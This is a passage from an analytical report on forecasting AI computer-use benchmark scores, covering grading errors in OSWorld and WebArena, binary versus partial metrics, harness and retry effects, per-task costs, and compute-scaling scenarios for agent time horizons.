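Vague instructions also test whether an agent can guess what was meant. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. The two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was clear enough to be fair. When XLANG Lab clarifies such an instruction, scores rise even if agents are no better at using the software.

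### The July 2025 repair

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent roughly two months fixing the reported problems. Many reports came from companies that test their own agents on OSWorld, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. These companies have more reason to report a script that rejected their agent's correct work than one that accepted its mistakes, so the repairs probably raised scores on balance.

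Many of the changes made the scripts more tolerant. When a task asks the agent to join two data files but doesn't mention their header rows, the script now accepts any sensible way of handling the headers. XLANG Lab had marked some tasks as impossible because it hadn't thought of a workaround, such as an extension that changes a code editor's background. Some document comparisons now give a mark between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail, so the score, which people usually read as binary, may include a little partial credit.

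Other changes made tasks harder by adding phrases such as "using only built-in features", which rule out workarounds that an agent could have used before. XLANG Lab also replaced websites that blocked automated visitors and moved testing to Amazon's cloud. Until the move, the speed of the tester's computer could affect the score, because a task might begin before its program had finished loading.

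XLANG Lab reports that it mainly changed the scripts, and reworded instructions only when it had to, so that scores would stay comparable. Epoch AI found that most instructions changed, which is hard to reconcile with that account unless many of the edits were minor. Either way, we can't tell from the instructions alone how much the repair changed the scores.

The most direct way to measure how the repair affected scores is to run the same agent on both versions of the test. XLANG Lab reran many agents on the repaired test, but its announcement doesn't list their original scores for comparison. The closest available pair is for ByteDance's UI-TARS. Wizwand lists version 1.5 at 42.5% on the original test, and XLANG Lab lists "UI-TARS", with no version given, at 40.0% on the repaired one. If each score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 2.5-point difference could easily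 be chance. This pair gives no sign that the repair raised scores sharply, but it is too weak to rule out a rise of several points.

A forecaster who wants to use both periods can add a step to the logistic curve:

log-odds of the score = a + bt + kR

Here t is time, R is 0 before the repair and 1 after it, and k is the effect of the repair. If no agent was tested on both versions, k is hard to separate from b, the speed of progress, because agents were improving while the test changed. Starting a new curve in July 2025 is safer. XLANG Lab likewise asks testers to compare results from the latest version with other results from the new benchmark.

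### Correct work marked as failure

Even the repaired scripts reject some correct work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, and judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) to be wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the script had rejected its answer, and in the other seven the task was broken. For OSWorld-Verified, 10 of 57 verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. One OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

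GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet independently judged all 150 runs, using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were all 74 runs for which the models gave different verdicts or types of failure, and 30 for which their answers matched. A majority vote settled disagreements. For the remaining 46 runs, the researchers accepted the models' shared answer.

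The percentages are uncertain. The 95% interval is 10% to 22% for all five benchmarks and, by the same method, about 10% to 29% for OSWorld alone. Neither interval accounts for differences between judges, which were large. On the 104 shared runs, Claude labeled 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one human group labeled 20.2% wrong. GPT-5.5 found 14 cases of wrongly rejected work with screenshots but only 8 without them.

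Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so they couldn't count undeserved passes like the one in the zoom task. A forecaster also can't correct a leaderboard by turning 17.5% of each agent's failures into passes, because a strict script can wrongly fail an agent only when the agent's work is correct, which is seldom true of a weak agent.

Suppose that a fixed share φ of the tasks can't be passed, because the task is broken or its script rejects correct work. If an agent would complete a share q of the tasks under fair conditions, and the faulty tasks are of average difficulty, then:

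recorded score = q × (1 − φ)

If q follows a logistic curve, this is the capped logistic curve used earlier, with a ceiling of 1 − φ. The table assumes that φ is 8%. It can't be above 9.8%, because one framework has scored 90.2%. The table's scores are the best score at OSWorld's launch, two scores from 2025, and 86.0%, the highest score for a single model in Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*.

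| Recorded score | Score on a fair test | Points lost | Share of recorded failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.24% | 13.3% | 1.1 | 1% |
| 43.9% | 47.7% | 3.8 | 7% |
| 62.9% | 68.4% | 5.5 | 15% |
| 86.0% | 93.5% | 7.5 | 53% |

At launch, wrong verdicts would have lowered the best model's score by about one point. At a score of 86%, they would account for more than half of the recorded failures, and the agent's real failure rate would be 6.5% instead of 14%. With the same φ, an agent would have to score about 67% for wrong verdicts to make up 17.5% of its recorded failures, as they did in the audit.

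These faults make progress look slower when scores are high. Between the last two rows, the recorded score gains 1.29 in log-odds, while the score on a fair test gains 1.89. A forecaster using the recorded scores would miss about a third of the improvement and might conclude that agents were leveling off.

### Finished workflows and partial scores

OSWorld 2.0 hosts its own websites, which removes most of the drift, but it has two headline scores. Epoch AI charts binary completion, while Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score because partial scores separate them better. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 41.7% on binary completion and 77.9% on partial score, so the benchmark looks much closer to solved in Steel.dev's ranking than in Epoch AI's chart.

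In theory, the choice of metric can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose every workflow has 27 checkpoints and an agent passes each one independently with probability r. The partial score is then r, and binary completion is r to the power of 27. If r rises from 90% to 95% to 98%, the partial score gains only eight points, but binary completion rises from 6% to 25% to 58%.

Real agents don't behave this way. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of the workflows in June, which would require passing 94% of checkpoints if each were independent. Its partial score was only 54.8%. If it had passed each checkpoint independently at that rate, it would have finished about one workflow in 11 million.

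Its failures must therefore cluster within workflows. Opus 4.8 passed every checkpoint on about a fifth of the workflows and averaged 43% on the rest. One reason is that the checkpoints depend on each other. In a September talk about *OSWORLD 2.0*, its lead author, Mengqi Yuan, pointed out that an agent can't complete a calculation without first collecting the right numbers. If the agent misreads an amount on a receipt, the total, the claim form and the final report may all be wrong.

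Another reason is that some workflows are much harder than others. A Stanford research group published pass-or-fail results by task for *OSWORLD 2.0*, covering eight models under various settings. The group fitted a statistical model with one ability number for each agent and one difficulty number for each task. On held-out results, it gave a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance of passing than a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time. That is impressive for such a simple model, although tasks that nearly every agent fails make prediction easier.

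Because failures cluster, the binary completion score has not risen much faster than the partial score. From Opus 4.8 in June to Fable 5.1 in September, the binary score rose by 21 points (1.01 in log-odds) and the partial score by 23 points (1.07). The task release changed in between, so the growth rates are unreliable, but on this evidence the two metrics differ far more in level than in growth rate.

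They can still disagree about a particular change. Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard gives these results for three changes of settings:

| Model and change | Binary | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium to maximum thinking | 9.3% to 8.3% | 33.9% to 41.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single to batched actions | 13.9% to 18.2% | 49.1% to 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 300 to 500 steps | 13.0% to 13.9% | 39.8% to 49.1% |

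With more thinking, Sonnet 4.6 gained almost eight points in partial score but finished one fewer workflow. Sending actions in batches let Opus 4.7 finish more workflows but barely changed its partial score. A developer can therefore make either change look like progress or no progress by choosing which number to publish.

It is also hard to tell from a partial score how much useful work an agent has done. Yuan explained that the designers give more weight to important or difficult checkpoints, and that the script grades each one separately. An agent can therefore earn credit for a late checkpoint after getting an earlier one wrong. A partial score of 55% doesn't mean that the agent has done 55% of the job.

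Binary scores have the opposite weakness, because a single grading error can turn a perfect run into a failure. If each of 27 checkpoints had just a 0.5% chance of rejecting correct work, independently of the others, a flawless agent would be marked as failing about 13% of the workflows. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes checks of its scripts for such errors but doesn't report an error rate per checkpoint. The audit of recorded failures didn't include this benchmark either, so the highest score a flawless agent could expect is still unknown.

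### OSWorld-Pro

Yi Dong's team at the chipmaker Nvidia designed OSWorld-Pro, released in September 2026, to show more of what happens during a run. Its tasks have an average of 9.2 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal on 75.7% of tasks, compared with its score of 83.4% on OSWorld. It completed 85.6% of the feasible subgoals overall.

OSWorld-Pro uses different tasks from OSWorld, so the gap of almost eight points between Opus 5's scores on the two tests doesn't measure how many of its OSWorld passes were undeserved. The OSWorld-Pro tasks involve an average of 3.45 applications instead of 1.34, and some run on unusual versions of Linux. The change lowers some models' scores far more than others'. MiniMax M3, an openly available Chinese model, fell from 75.2% on OSWorld to 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro.

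As on OSWorld 2.0, the ranking depends on the metric. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals, well ahead of Opus 5, but it completed all of them on 74.8% of the tasks, slightly behind Opus 5, whose failures were concentrated in fewer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better than both, fully completing 77.7% of tasks.

The language model that grades the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% for an independent human reviewer. But an error rate near 6% per subgoal matters because a task typically has about nine subgoals, and all of them must pass. With 305 tasks, each score also has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the order of the top models is uncertain. Forecasts for OSWorld-Pro need a separate trend curve, which can't be fitted yet because there are results from only one date.

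### Why 20.6% and 72.6% do not make a trend

The best published score on OSWorld 2.0 was 20.6% in June 2026, and in September OpenAI announced a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. A straight line through these two scores rises 52 points in three months and would reach 100% less than two months later.

Most of that rise comes from the change of metric, from binary completion (20.6%) to a partial score (72.6%). Opus 4.8's partial score in June was already 54.8%, so the change of metric accounts for 34 of the 52 points.

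The remaining 18 points reflect both better agents and different test conditions. OpenAI tested only the offline tasks of the August release and reported each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% under these conditions and 62.7% in Snorkel AI's run, so the conditions may have added about three points. The fairest comparison is between OpenAI's two models on the same offline tasks, where Astra beat Sol by 6.9 points.

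For binary completion, the right comparison for the 20.6% is the October test by Wang and colleagues, in which Astra finished about 32% of the workflows. The rate rose about 11 points in four months, but the tasks also changed in that time.

Anthropic tested two models both before and after it adopted the August release with its own corrections, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of the change. Claude Opus 5's partial score rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, and Claude Fable 5's from 66.1% to 72.9%, an average gain of 0.28 in log-odds. Applying the same gain to the 55.7% that Anthropic had listed for Opus 4.8 gives about 62.5% under the new conditions. Fable 5.1, at 77.9%, is then about 15 points ahead of Opus 4.8 instead of 22, so nearly a third of the apparent progress would come from the changed test.

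Two models are a weak basis for adjusting scores between the two releases, and the adjustment may reflect changes to Anthropic's harness as well as to the tasks. The Fable models also scored zero on some tasks because Anthropic's safeguards intervened, which lowers their scores for a reason unrelated to skill. Adjusting is still better than treating the two releases as the same test. OpenAI avoided the problem in its own comparison by using Claude scores from the official settings instead of Anthropic's modified ones.

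### A checklist for putting two scores on one curve

Scores that differ on either of the first two points below need separate curves, unless enough systems were tested both ways to estimate the effect. A difference on the later points needs a correction if one is known, or a wider forecast range if not.

1. **Metric.** Compare binary scores with binary scores and partial scores with partial scores. No general formula converts one into the other.
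2. **Tasks.** Check the release and the subset. Even the total matters: an agent that passes 86% of OSWorld's 361 usual tasks scores only 84% if the tester adds the eight Google Drive tasks and they all fail.
3. **Grader.** Look for changes to the scripts and to any language model that judges the work. Steel.dev's notes show that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as a grader on OSWorld 2.0, while Google used the official evaluator.
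4. **Harness and limits.** Match the tools, the step limit and the number of attempts. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.
5. **Choice of run.** Find out whether the score is an average or a maximum. Steel.dev records five-run averages for Anthropic's models on OSWorld-Verified, but Google reported the best of three runs for Gemini 4 Argon on OSWorld 2.0. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, taking the best of three adds about 1.3 points on average.
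6. **Date of the run.** For tasks on live websites, use the date when the agent took the test, since the sites may have changed before the score appeared.
7. **Original source.** Trace the number to whoever ran the test. Snorkel AI's write-up of Yuan's talk puts Fable 5.1's binary completion above 45%, while Anthropic reported 41.7%.

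## What pushes scores up, and whether it can continue

A later score can be higher than an earlier one on the same tasks under the same rules because the model had more training, the harness improved, or the testers paid for more attempts. A curve fitted to scores over time combines these inputs and assumes that they will all keep growing as before, but some can't. Removing an unnecessary part of a harness can raise scores only once, and spending on attempts is limited because few customers would pay an agent more for a job than they would pay a person.

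### Better harnesses

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026), from Simular Research, measures how much a harness can add when the model stays the same. Simular's older system, Agent S2, had a manager that split each task into subgoals and a worker that carried them out. With GPT-5 as the model, it completed 48.8% of OSWorld tasks. Removing the manager and letting the worker change its plan at any time raised the score to 57.9%. The next version, Agent S3, also let the worker write and run scripts for suitable parts of a task, such as bulk edits to a file, and scored 62.6%. The average time per task fell from 39 minutes to 15.

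The total gain is 13.8 points, or 0.56 in log-odds. At their pace from June 2025 to August 2026, the best single models took almost four months to gain that much. Two-thirds of the gain came from removing the manager. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues think recent models can keep track of a short plan on their own, and that a separate planner sometimes keeps them on outdated subgoals. Removing the manager can only help once, so a forecaster shouldn't expect a gain like this every year.

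### Several attempts at each task

The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Behavior Judge, which Simular introduced in October 2025, takes advantage of this by running Agent S3 on a task up to ten times, each time in a fresh copy of the virtual machine. A language model compares the screenshots from before and after each action and notes what changed. For clicks, it also gets a marker at the pointer's position and an enlarged view of that area three seconds later, which helps it detect failures such as a click on "Save" that didn't save the file. A judge model then reads the notes on all the runs together and picks one run as the agent's answer.

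Running GPT-5 ten times and choosing one attempt by comparing them raised the score to 69.9%, from an average of 62.6% for a single attempt. The weaker GPT-5 Mini gained more, going from 49.8% to 60.2%. The 72.6% that narrowly beat OSWorld's human testers came from five runs of GPT-5 and five of Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing the runs with one another was essential to these gains, as GPT-5 Mini scored only 50.4% when another judge marked each run separately and the highest mark won.

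The returns from extra runs diminish quickly. Picking from four GPT-5 runs gave a score of 66.5%, so each doubling of the number of runs added about two points. The judge can also only pick a successful run if there is one. At least one of the four runs succeeded on 74.7% of the tasks, so even a perfect judge could not have scored higher than that. Using one run from each of four different models raised this limit to 80.5%, but the judge's picks scored 68.4%, less than when it chose from GPT-5 and Opus runs alone.

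A single run cost an average of 72 cents, while ten runs with judging cost between $7 and $9. The extra runs and judging raised the log-odds of success by 0.33, about as much as the best single models improve in two months. Many users can't use this method, because the attempts must start from the same state and must not affect anything outside their own virtual machine. For example, ten attempts at a real expenses claim could submit ten claims.

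### More computation per attempt

Developers can also use more compute on a single attempt by allowing more steps or more reasoning before each step. In January 2025, OpenAI found that its Computer-Using Agent scored higher on OSWorld when it was allowed more steps, reaching 38.1%. But GPT-5.5's success rate on OSWorld 2.0 was about the same with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps.

*OSWORLD 2.0* gives each model's average cost per attempt. The last column below divides that cost by the success rate, so it includes the money spent on failed attempts.

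| Model | Binary | Output tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Cost per finished workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched actions | 20.6% | 224,000 | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single actions | 18.5% | 259,500 | $76.10 | $411 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched actions | 18.2% | 150,000 | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5, batched actions | 13.0% | 37,100 | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single actions | 8.3% | 185,900 | $22.30 | $269 |
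| Kimi K2.6, single actions | 4.6% | 63,000 | $6.60 | $143 |
| MiniMax M3, single actions | 4.6% | 70,800 | $2.40 | $52 |

Opus 4.8's score rose from 18.5% to 20.6%, and its cost fell slightly, when the harness let it send several actions in one step. The gain is about two workflows and could be chance, but the partial score also rose, from 49.3% to 54.8%.

Output tokens, the pieces of text the model writes, probably account for a small part of the $72. Even at the $50 per million that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra's output, 224,000 tokens would cost about $11. Much of the rest probably pays for input, because agents usually reread a growing history of screenshots and actions at every step.

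Opus 4.8, which had the best score, cost $39 more per attempt than Opus 4.7 and finished 2.4 more workflows in every hundred, so each extra finished workflow cost about $1,600. *OSWORLD 2.0* estimates that each further percentage point took 25,000 to 30,000 more output tokens per task. At that rate, going from Opus 4.8's 20.6% to 50% would take roughly 735,000 to 880,000 more tokens per task, bringing the total to more than four times what Opus 4.8 used.

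That extrapolation is probably too pessimistic. The estimate compares GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so it mixes the effect of extra tokens with every other difference between the models. It describes the scores that a given amount of spending could achieve in June 2026, and a better model can reach the same score with fewer tokens.

### Less wasted effort

In June 2025, agents had many unnecessary steps to cut. For *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) worked out by hand the steps a person would take on each of OSWorld's 369 tasks and compared them with the runs of 16 agents. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The best one had a success rate of 42.5%, but scored only 17.4% on the strictest metric, which also counts efficiency.

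They also timed Agent S2 on 37 tasks, using GPT-4.1 for most of its reasoning. Planning the next action and reflecting on the last one took 75% to 94% of the time. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones because the model had more history to process. An agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which should take a person less than 30 seconds.

Wasted steps can lower an agent's success rate as well as its speed. With a limit of 50 steps, an agent that takes 2.7 times the necessary number runs out of steps on any task that needs more than 18. At 1.4 times, it can finish tasks that need up to 35. An agent that wastes fewer steps can therefore score higher without learning to do anything new. There is a limit to how many steps an agent can cut, though batching actions and using scripts can let it take fewer steps than a person clicking through the same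 task.

GPT-6 Astra shows that efficiency was still improving quickly in September 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0 while taking 47% less time, about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. These times come from latency simulations and don't translate directly into cost. OpenAI also sells a fast mode that runs Astra at up to twice the speed for twice the price, so a customer can buy speed without any gain in efficiency.

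A test outside the benchmarks gave a similar result. According to OpenAI's *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra*, the accounting software company Basis found that Astra completed a 50-tab tax workbook in half the time Sol needed. This adds only a little to the benchmark result, because it is one workbook in a customer story that OpenAI published to promote the model.

### Should a forecast fix the budget?

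A forecaster can separate spending from other progress by adding a term to the logistic curve:

log-odds of the score = a + bt + g · log2(B/B₀)

Here B is the budget per task, B₀ is the starting budget, and g is the gain in log-odds each time the budget doubles. The speed b now measures progress at a constant budget.

In Behavior Judge, going from one run to ten, or 3.3 doublings, added 0.33 in log-odds, so g is roughly 0.1. The best single models on OSWorld gained about 1.8 in log-odds a year from June 2025 to August 2026. If budgets had doubled each year and been spent on retries, they would have accounted for about 5% of that gain. To account for a quarter of it, budgets would have had to grow more than twentyfold in a year.

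Other ways of spending may have better returns. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by 0.55 in log-odds on OSWorld 2.0 and by a factor of six in output tokens. If tokens account for the whole difference in log-odds, g is 0.21. Even then, a yearly doubling would explain only about an eighth of a gain like OSWorld's. Most of the climb therefore probably came from better models and harnesses, and would continue if budgets stopped growing.

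A forecast of the highest published score should allow the budget to grow, because developers can spend heavily on a test they want to win. But one run of all 108 workflows at $72 each costs about $7,800, and a five-run average costs about $39,000, which is a lot for an academic group that wants to check a company's result.

A forecast of what agents will do for a paying customer should fix the budget, or at least cap it. Opus 4.8 cost $72, whether or not it finished, on a workflow that takes a person about 1.6 hours, or $45 per hour of human work. Two more doublings would bring that to about $180 per hour, more than many employers pay for office work. A forecaster could reasonably draw one curve for runs under about $25 and another for runs at any price. If only the second keeps rising, the progress is coming from larger budgets.

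### Training aimed at computer use

Developers teach models to use computers mainly through demonstrations and reinforcement learning. For demonstrations, they record the screens, clicks and keystrokes of people at work. They turn each recording into screenshots, each paired with the person's next action, often add written reasoning, and train the model to predict the action. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in simulated software, a script checks the results, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely.

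OpenAI's *Operator system card* describes an early agent that learned to view the screen and use a cursor and keyboard as a person would. Training has since moved towards longer tasks. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to large-scale general training combined with reinforcement learning on increasingly long tasks.

Long tasks are harder to learn from. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, about 60% of ten-attempt batches contain no success, and a pass-or-fail check then leaves nothing for training to reinforce. Checkpoints help by giving credit for partial progress, but someone has to write them. Good tasks are also scarce. OSWorld 2.0 reports that a language model asked to propose workflows produced unrealistic files, strung together unrelated operations and left loopholes in the scoring. Questionnaires also yielded few usable tasks,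 because people struggled to judge how complex a task should be.

Software companies can supply better material because they know how customers use their programs. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026), published on 6 October, describes turning contracting workflows into tasks for training and evaluating agents. Ironclad, which makes contracting software, is the first of a small number of planned partners. OpenAI wants agents to learn a company's business rules, carry out work in many steps and check the result against the original requirements. Skipping checks was one of the main reasons agents failed on OSWorld 2.0, so this training could improve their scores there even if none of the benchmark's tasks involve contracts.

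Healthcare is another target. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (16 November 2026) lists work with Cigna Healthcare, CVS Health and others. One job is requesting approval for an MRI scan, which requires finding information in a patient's record and entering it in an insurer's portal.

Such training can raise benchmark scores faster than the general ability they are meant to measure. An agent that has practised thousands of tasks in one contracting program will probably improve more there than in a rival's program, so a test built on the first program would overstate its general skill with contracts. New tasks in the same program would show whether the agent had merely memorised answers, but testing whether the skill transfers requires different software.

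The gains from Sol to Astra in OpenAI's launch results vary widely, even among tests that involve related skills:

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Finding the right spot on a screen | 76.9% | 92.7% | 1.34 |
| AutomationBench | Professional tasks | 18.1% | 41.4% | 1.16 |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline, partial score | Long desktop workflows | 65.7% | 72.6% | 0.32 |
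| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work with mixed tools | 53.6% | 59.3% | 0.23 |

Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find a button on the screen, rose about four times as much as scores on OSWorld 2.0, which tests long workflows. A forecaster who used ScreenSpot-Pro to predict progress in computer use would have expected a much larger rise on OSWorld 2.0. Accurate clicking helps, but agents fail long workflows mainly because they lose track of requirements and information.

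These results don't prove that OpenAI trained for particular tests, since Astra also made large gains in mathematics and science. But narrow training could explain why MiniMax M3 scored much lower on the harder OSWorld-Pro than on OSWorld. The steeper curve is the right one for forecasting scores on the same test, as long as developers keep working on that skill. Gains on tests that developers have had less time to train for are a safer guide to performance on new tasks.

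### Can the growth in training continue?

If larger budgets explain only a small part of the rise, the forecast depends mostly on whether training keeps producing better models. Franzen reports that Aidan Clark, a researcher at OpenAI, said at a launch briefing that Astra was the company's largest training run. From tests during the run, Clark also judged that the jump in capabilities from Sol to Astra was larger than the one that had produced Sol. OpenAI was promoting its product, but his account suggests that neither the size of its training runs nor the benefit from enlarging them had levelled off by September 2026.

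If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, sustaining a steady trend requires multiplying compute by the same factor for each equal gain. A developer that has just finished its largest training run needs several times as many chips, and the money and electricity for them, to repeat the gain. That growth can't continue indefinitely, although the limit may be years away.

The effect of a slowdown depends on how much of past progress came from growing compute. Let D be the doubling time of the time horizon, s the share of its growth that depends on compute, and f the new growth rate of compute as a fraction of the old one. The new doubling time is:

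D′ = D / (1 − s(1 − f))

If half of progress depends on compute and compute starts growing half as fast, the time horizon grows at 75% of its former rate. The share that depends on compute is hard to estimate because researchers also need compute to test better training methods, which may look like a separate source of progress. A slowdown in compute could therefore slow improvements in training methods too.

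Claude Opus 5's September 2026 score on OSWorld 2.0 implied a horizon of 59 minutes. An eight-hour horizon, about one working day, is three doublings away. The table starts from that score and uses a doubling time of 5.0 months, the slower of the two estimated earlier from OSWorld.

| Scenario from September 2026 | Doubling time | Eight-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Progress 1.4 times as fast | 3.6 months | July 2027 |
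| Past rate continues | 5.0 months | December 2027 |
| Compute grows half as fast, half of progress depends on it | 6.7 months | May 2028 |
| Compute grows half as fast, all progress depends on it | 10 months | March 2029 |
| Compute stops growing, half of progress depends on it | 10 months | March 2029 |

These dates show how sensitive the forecast is. They are at least as uncertain as the conversion from scores to horizons, and they are calculated as if any change took effect at once. In practice, a cut in spending would take time to affect scores, because developers have probably already trained or begun training many of the models they will release in the next few months. The forecast that agents will finish half of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows between December 2026 and March 2027 therefore hardly depends on changes in compute now.

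The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI has begun to help build its successors. Clark described Astra as the first OpenAI model for which earlier models played a major role in supervising the training. If such help lets researchers run more experiments with the same chips, progress could continue or speed up even while compute grows more slowly. The factor of 1.4 in the table is the estimate, reported earlier, of how much progress across all developers has accelerated since October 2025. Dividing the 5.0-month doubling time by 1.4 gives 3.6 months, close to the 3.7 months measured on OSWorld between June 2025 and June 2026. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the OSWorld estimate rests mostly on two scores and part of that period came before the acceleration.

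More efficient agents could speed up training too. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task, and an agent that finishes in 40 minutes instead of 75 can make almost twice as many in the same time. But as agents improve, developers have to train them on longer tasks to keep teaching them something new, which offsets some of the time saved.

The recent growth rate is a reasonable central estimate for forecasts up to mid-2027, because the latest large training run still produced a clear gain. For later forecasts, the range of dates should extend further on the late side than on the early side, because in these scenarios a slowdown in compute delays the eight-hour horizon by five to fifteen months, while the faster pace brings it forward by less than five.

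## Benchmark curves that flattened, and curves that jumped

On several well-known AI tests, some scores stalled for years and others rose within months by far more than their earlier pace implied. Forecasts based on a recent growth rate miss such changes because they assume that the curve will keep its shape. Most of the cases below include a logistic curve drawn through two earlier scores to show roughly how wrong a forecaster would have been.

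### Telephone speech recognition

Speech researchers measure word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In the mid-1990s, error rates were above 40% on Switchboard, a standard test made up of recorded phone calls between strangers. By 2000, a Cambridge University system had reached 19.3%. A logistic curve through 40% in 1995 and 19.3% in 2000 falls below 3% by 2011.

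The actual error rate hardly moved. A 2012 review by Hinton, Deng and colleagues, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, reports that a strong system of the older type, trained on more than 2,000 hours of speech, had an error rate of 17.1% on the same calls. Such systems described each speech sound with a mixture of bell curves, and extra data and tuning brought smaller and smaller gains. The US defence research agency's large programme on telephone speech also ended around 2005, which probably reduced effort on the problem.

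In 2011, Seide, Li and Yu at Microsoft replaced the bell curves with a deep neural network, and the error rate fell from 23.6% to 16.1% with the same 309 hours of training speech. By October 2016, another Microsoft team had reached 5.9%, about level with professional transcribers. A curve through the older systems' scores from 2000 and 2011 would have given about 16% for 2016. Extrapolation on this test was therefore far too optimistic in 2000 and far too pessimistic in 2011.

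### WebArena and its wrongly graded tasks

WebArena, released in July 2023, has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. People completed 78.24% of the tasks its designers gave them, and the best agent at launch, built on GPT-4, completed 14.4%. Scores then rose quickly for a year and slowly afterwards.

The table compares the records with two logistic curves through the scores from July 2023 and August 2024. One curve levels off at 100% and the other at 80%. The records from August 2024 to January 2026 come from Steel.dev, and the last record comes from Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena All tasks*.

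| Date | Best score | System | Curve without a ceiling | Curve with an 80% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 14.4% | GPT-4 | Used in the fit | Used in the fit |
| August 2024 | 57.1% | Jace.AI | Used in the fit | Used in the fit |
| February 2025 | 61.7% | IBM CUGA | 77.6% | 70.8% |
| October 2025 | 68.0% | Claude Code with GBOX | 92.5% | 77.7% |
| January 2026 | 71.6% | OpAgent | 95.2% | 78.7% |
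| May 2026 | 75.7% | cotomi Act | 97.4% | 79.4% |

The 80% ceiling comes from *WebChoreArena* (2025), which reviewed WebArena, leaving out the map site, before introducing a harder set of tasks on the same websites. Three different agents had all failed 229 of the 684 tasks, and the review found faults in about 134 of those. In 75 cases the task description or the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous. In the other 59 the grader was at fault, for instance because it required an exact string when the task didn't instruct the agent to reply with nothing else. Because the faulty tasks were 20% of the total, *WebChoreArena* predicted that scores would stay near 80%.

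With that ceiling, the forecast for May 2026 misses by 3.7 points instead of 21.7. Faulty tasks would then explain more than four-fifths of the shortfall by that date, but only about 43% of the shortfall in February 2025, when scores were still well below the ceiling. The starting point may explain part of the rest. Jace.AI's 57.1% was self-reported and stood as the record for about five months, so it may have made the early climb look steeper than it was.

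Later audits support a ceiling of about that height. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people check GPT-5.5's failed runs on a 165-task subset. Across four test settings, the grader had rejected 15.5% to 24.6% of the runs that actually succeeded. A perfect agent whose runs were rejected at the same rates would score 75% to 85%. But the GPT-5.5 agent scored only 26% to 31% before correction, and a stronger one might avoid some rejections by formatting its answers better. WebArena did slightly worse than OSWorld in the audit by Dong and colleagues, with 5 wrong verdicts among 23 recorded failures.

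The faults also split the benchmark into versions. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a computer-use agent, corrected 71 tasks with wrong labels and changed the grading before testing its agent. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks, and its new grader cut wrongly rejected successes by about 11% for the one agent it tested. Scores from each revised version need their own curve. Even on the original version, WebTactix, an agent from February 2026, scores 73.2% on all tasks and 74.3% when 13 tasks recorded as not applicable are excluded.

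Falling interest probably held the record down too. Only one of the twenty highest entries on Steel.dev's leaderboard came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and that was OpenAI's Operator in January 2025. Smaller teams set the later records with frameworks built around existing models. *OpAgent* (2026) reports that its framework scored 71.6%, while a single model the team had trained for web browsing scored 38.1% even with five attempts per task. By November 2026, the newest models were appearing instead on a successor, *WebArena-Pro* (2026), where OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first at 62.3%, each in its developer's own coding harness.

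Web agents kept improving while the WebArena curve flattened. On WebChoreArena's tasks, GPT-4o scored 3.4% and GPT-5, released about 15 months later, scored 48.3%. During roughly the same period, the WebArena record rose only from 57.1% to 68.0%. A forecaster who took the flattening curve as a limit on web agents would have badly underestimated their progress on WebChoreArena.

### ImageNet and the limits of a single label

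In ImageNet's best-known test, a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet chose the listed category for 63.3% of them, and by January 2021 the record was 90.2%. At the same pace in log-odds, the record would have reached 93.3% in February 2023, but it was 91.1%.
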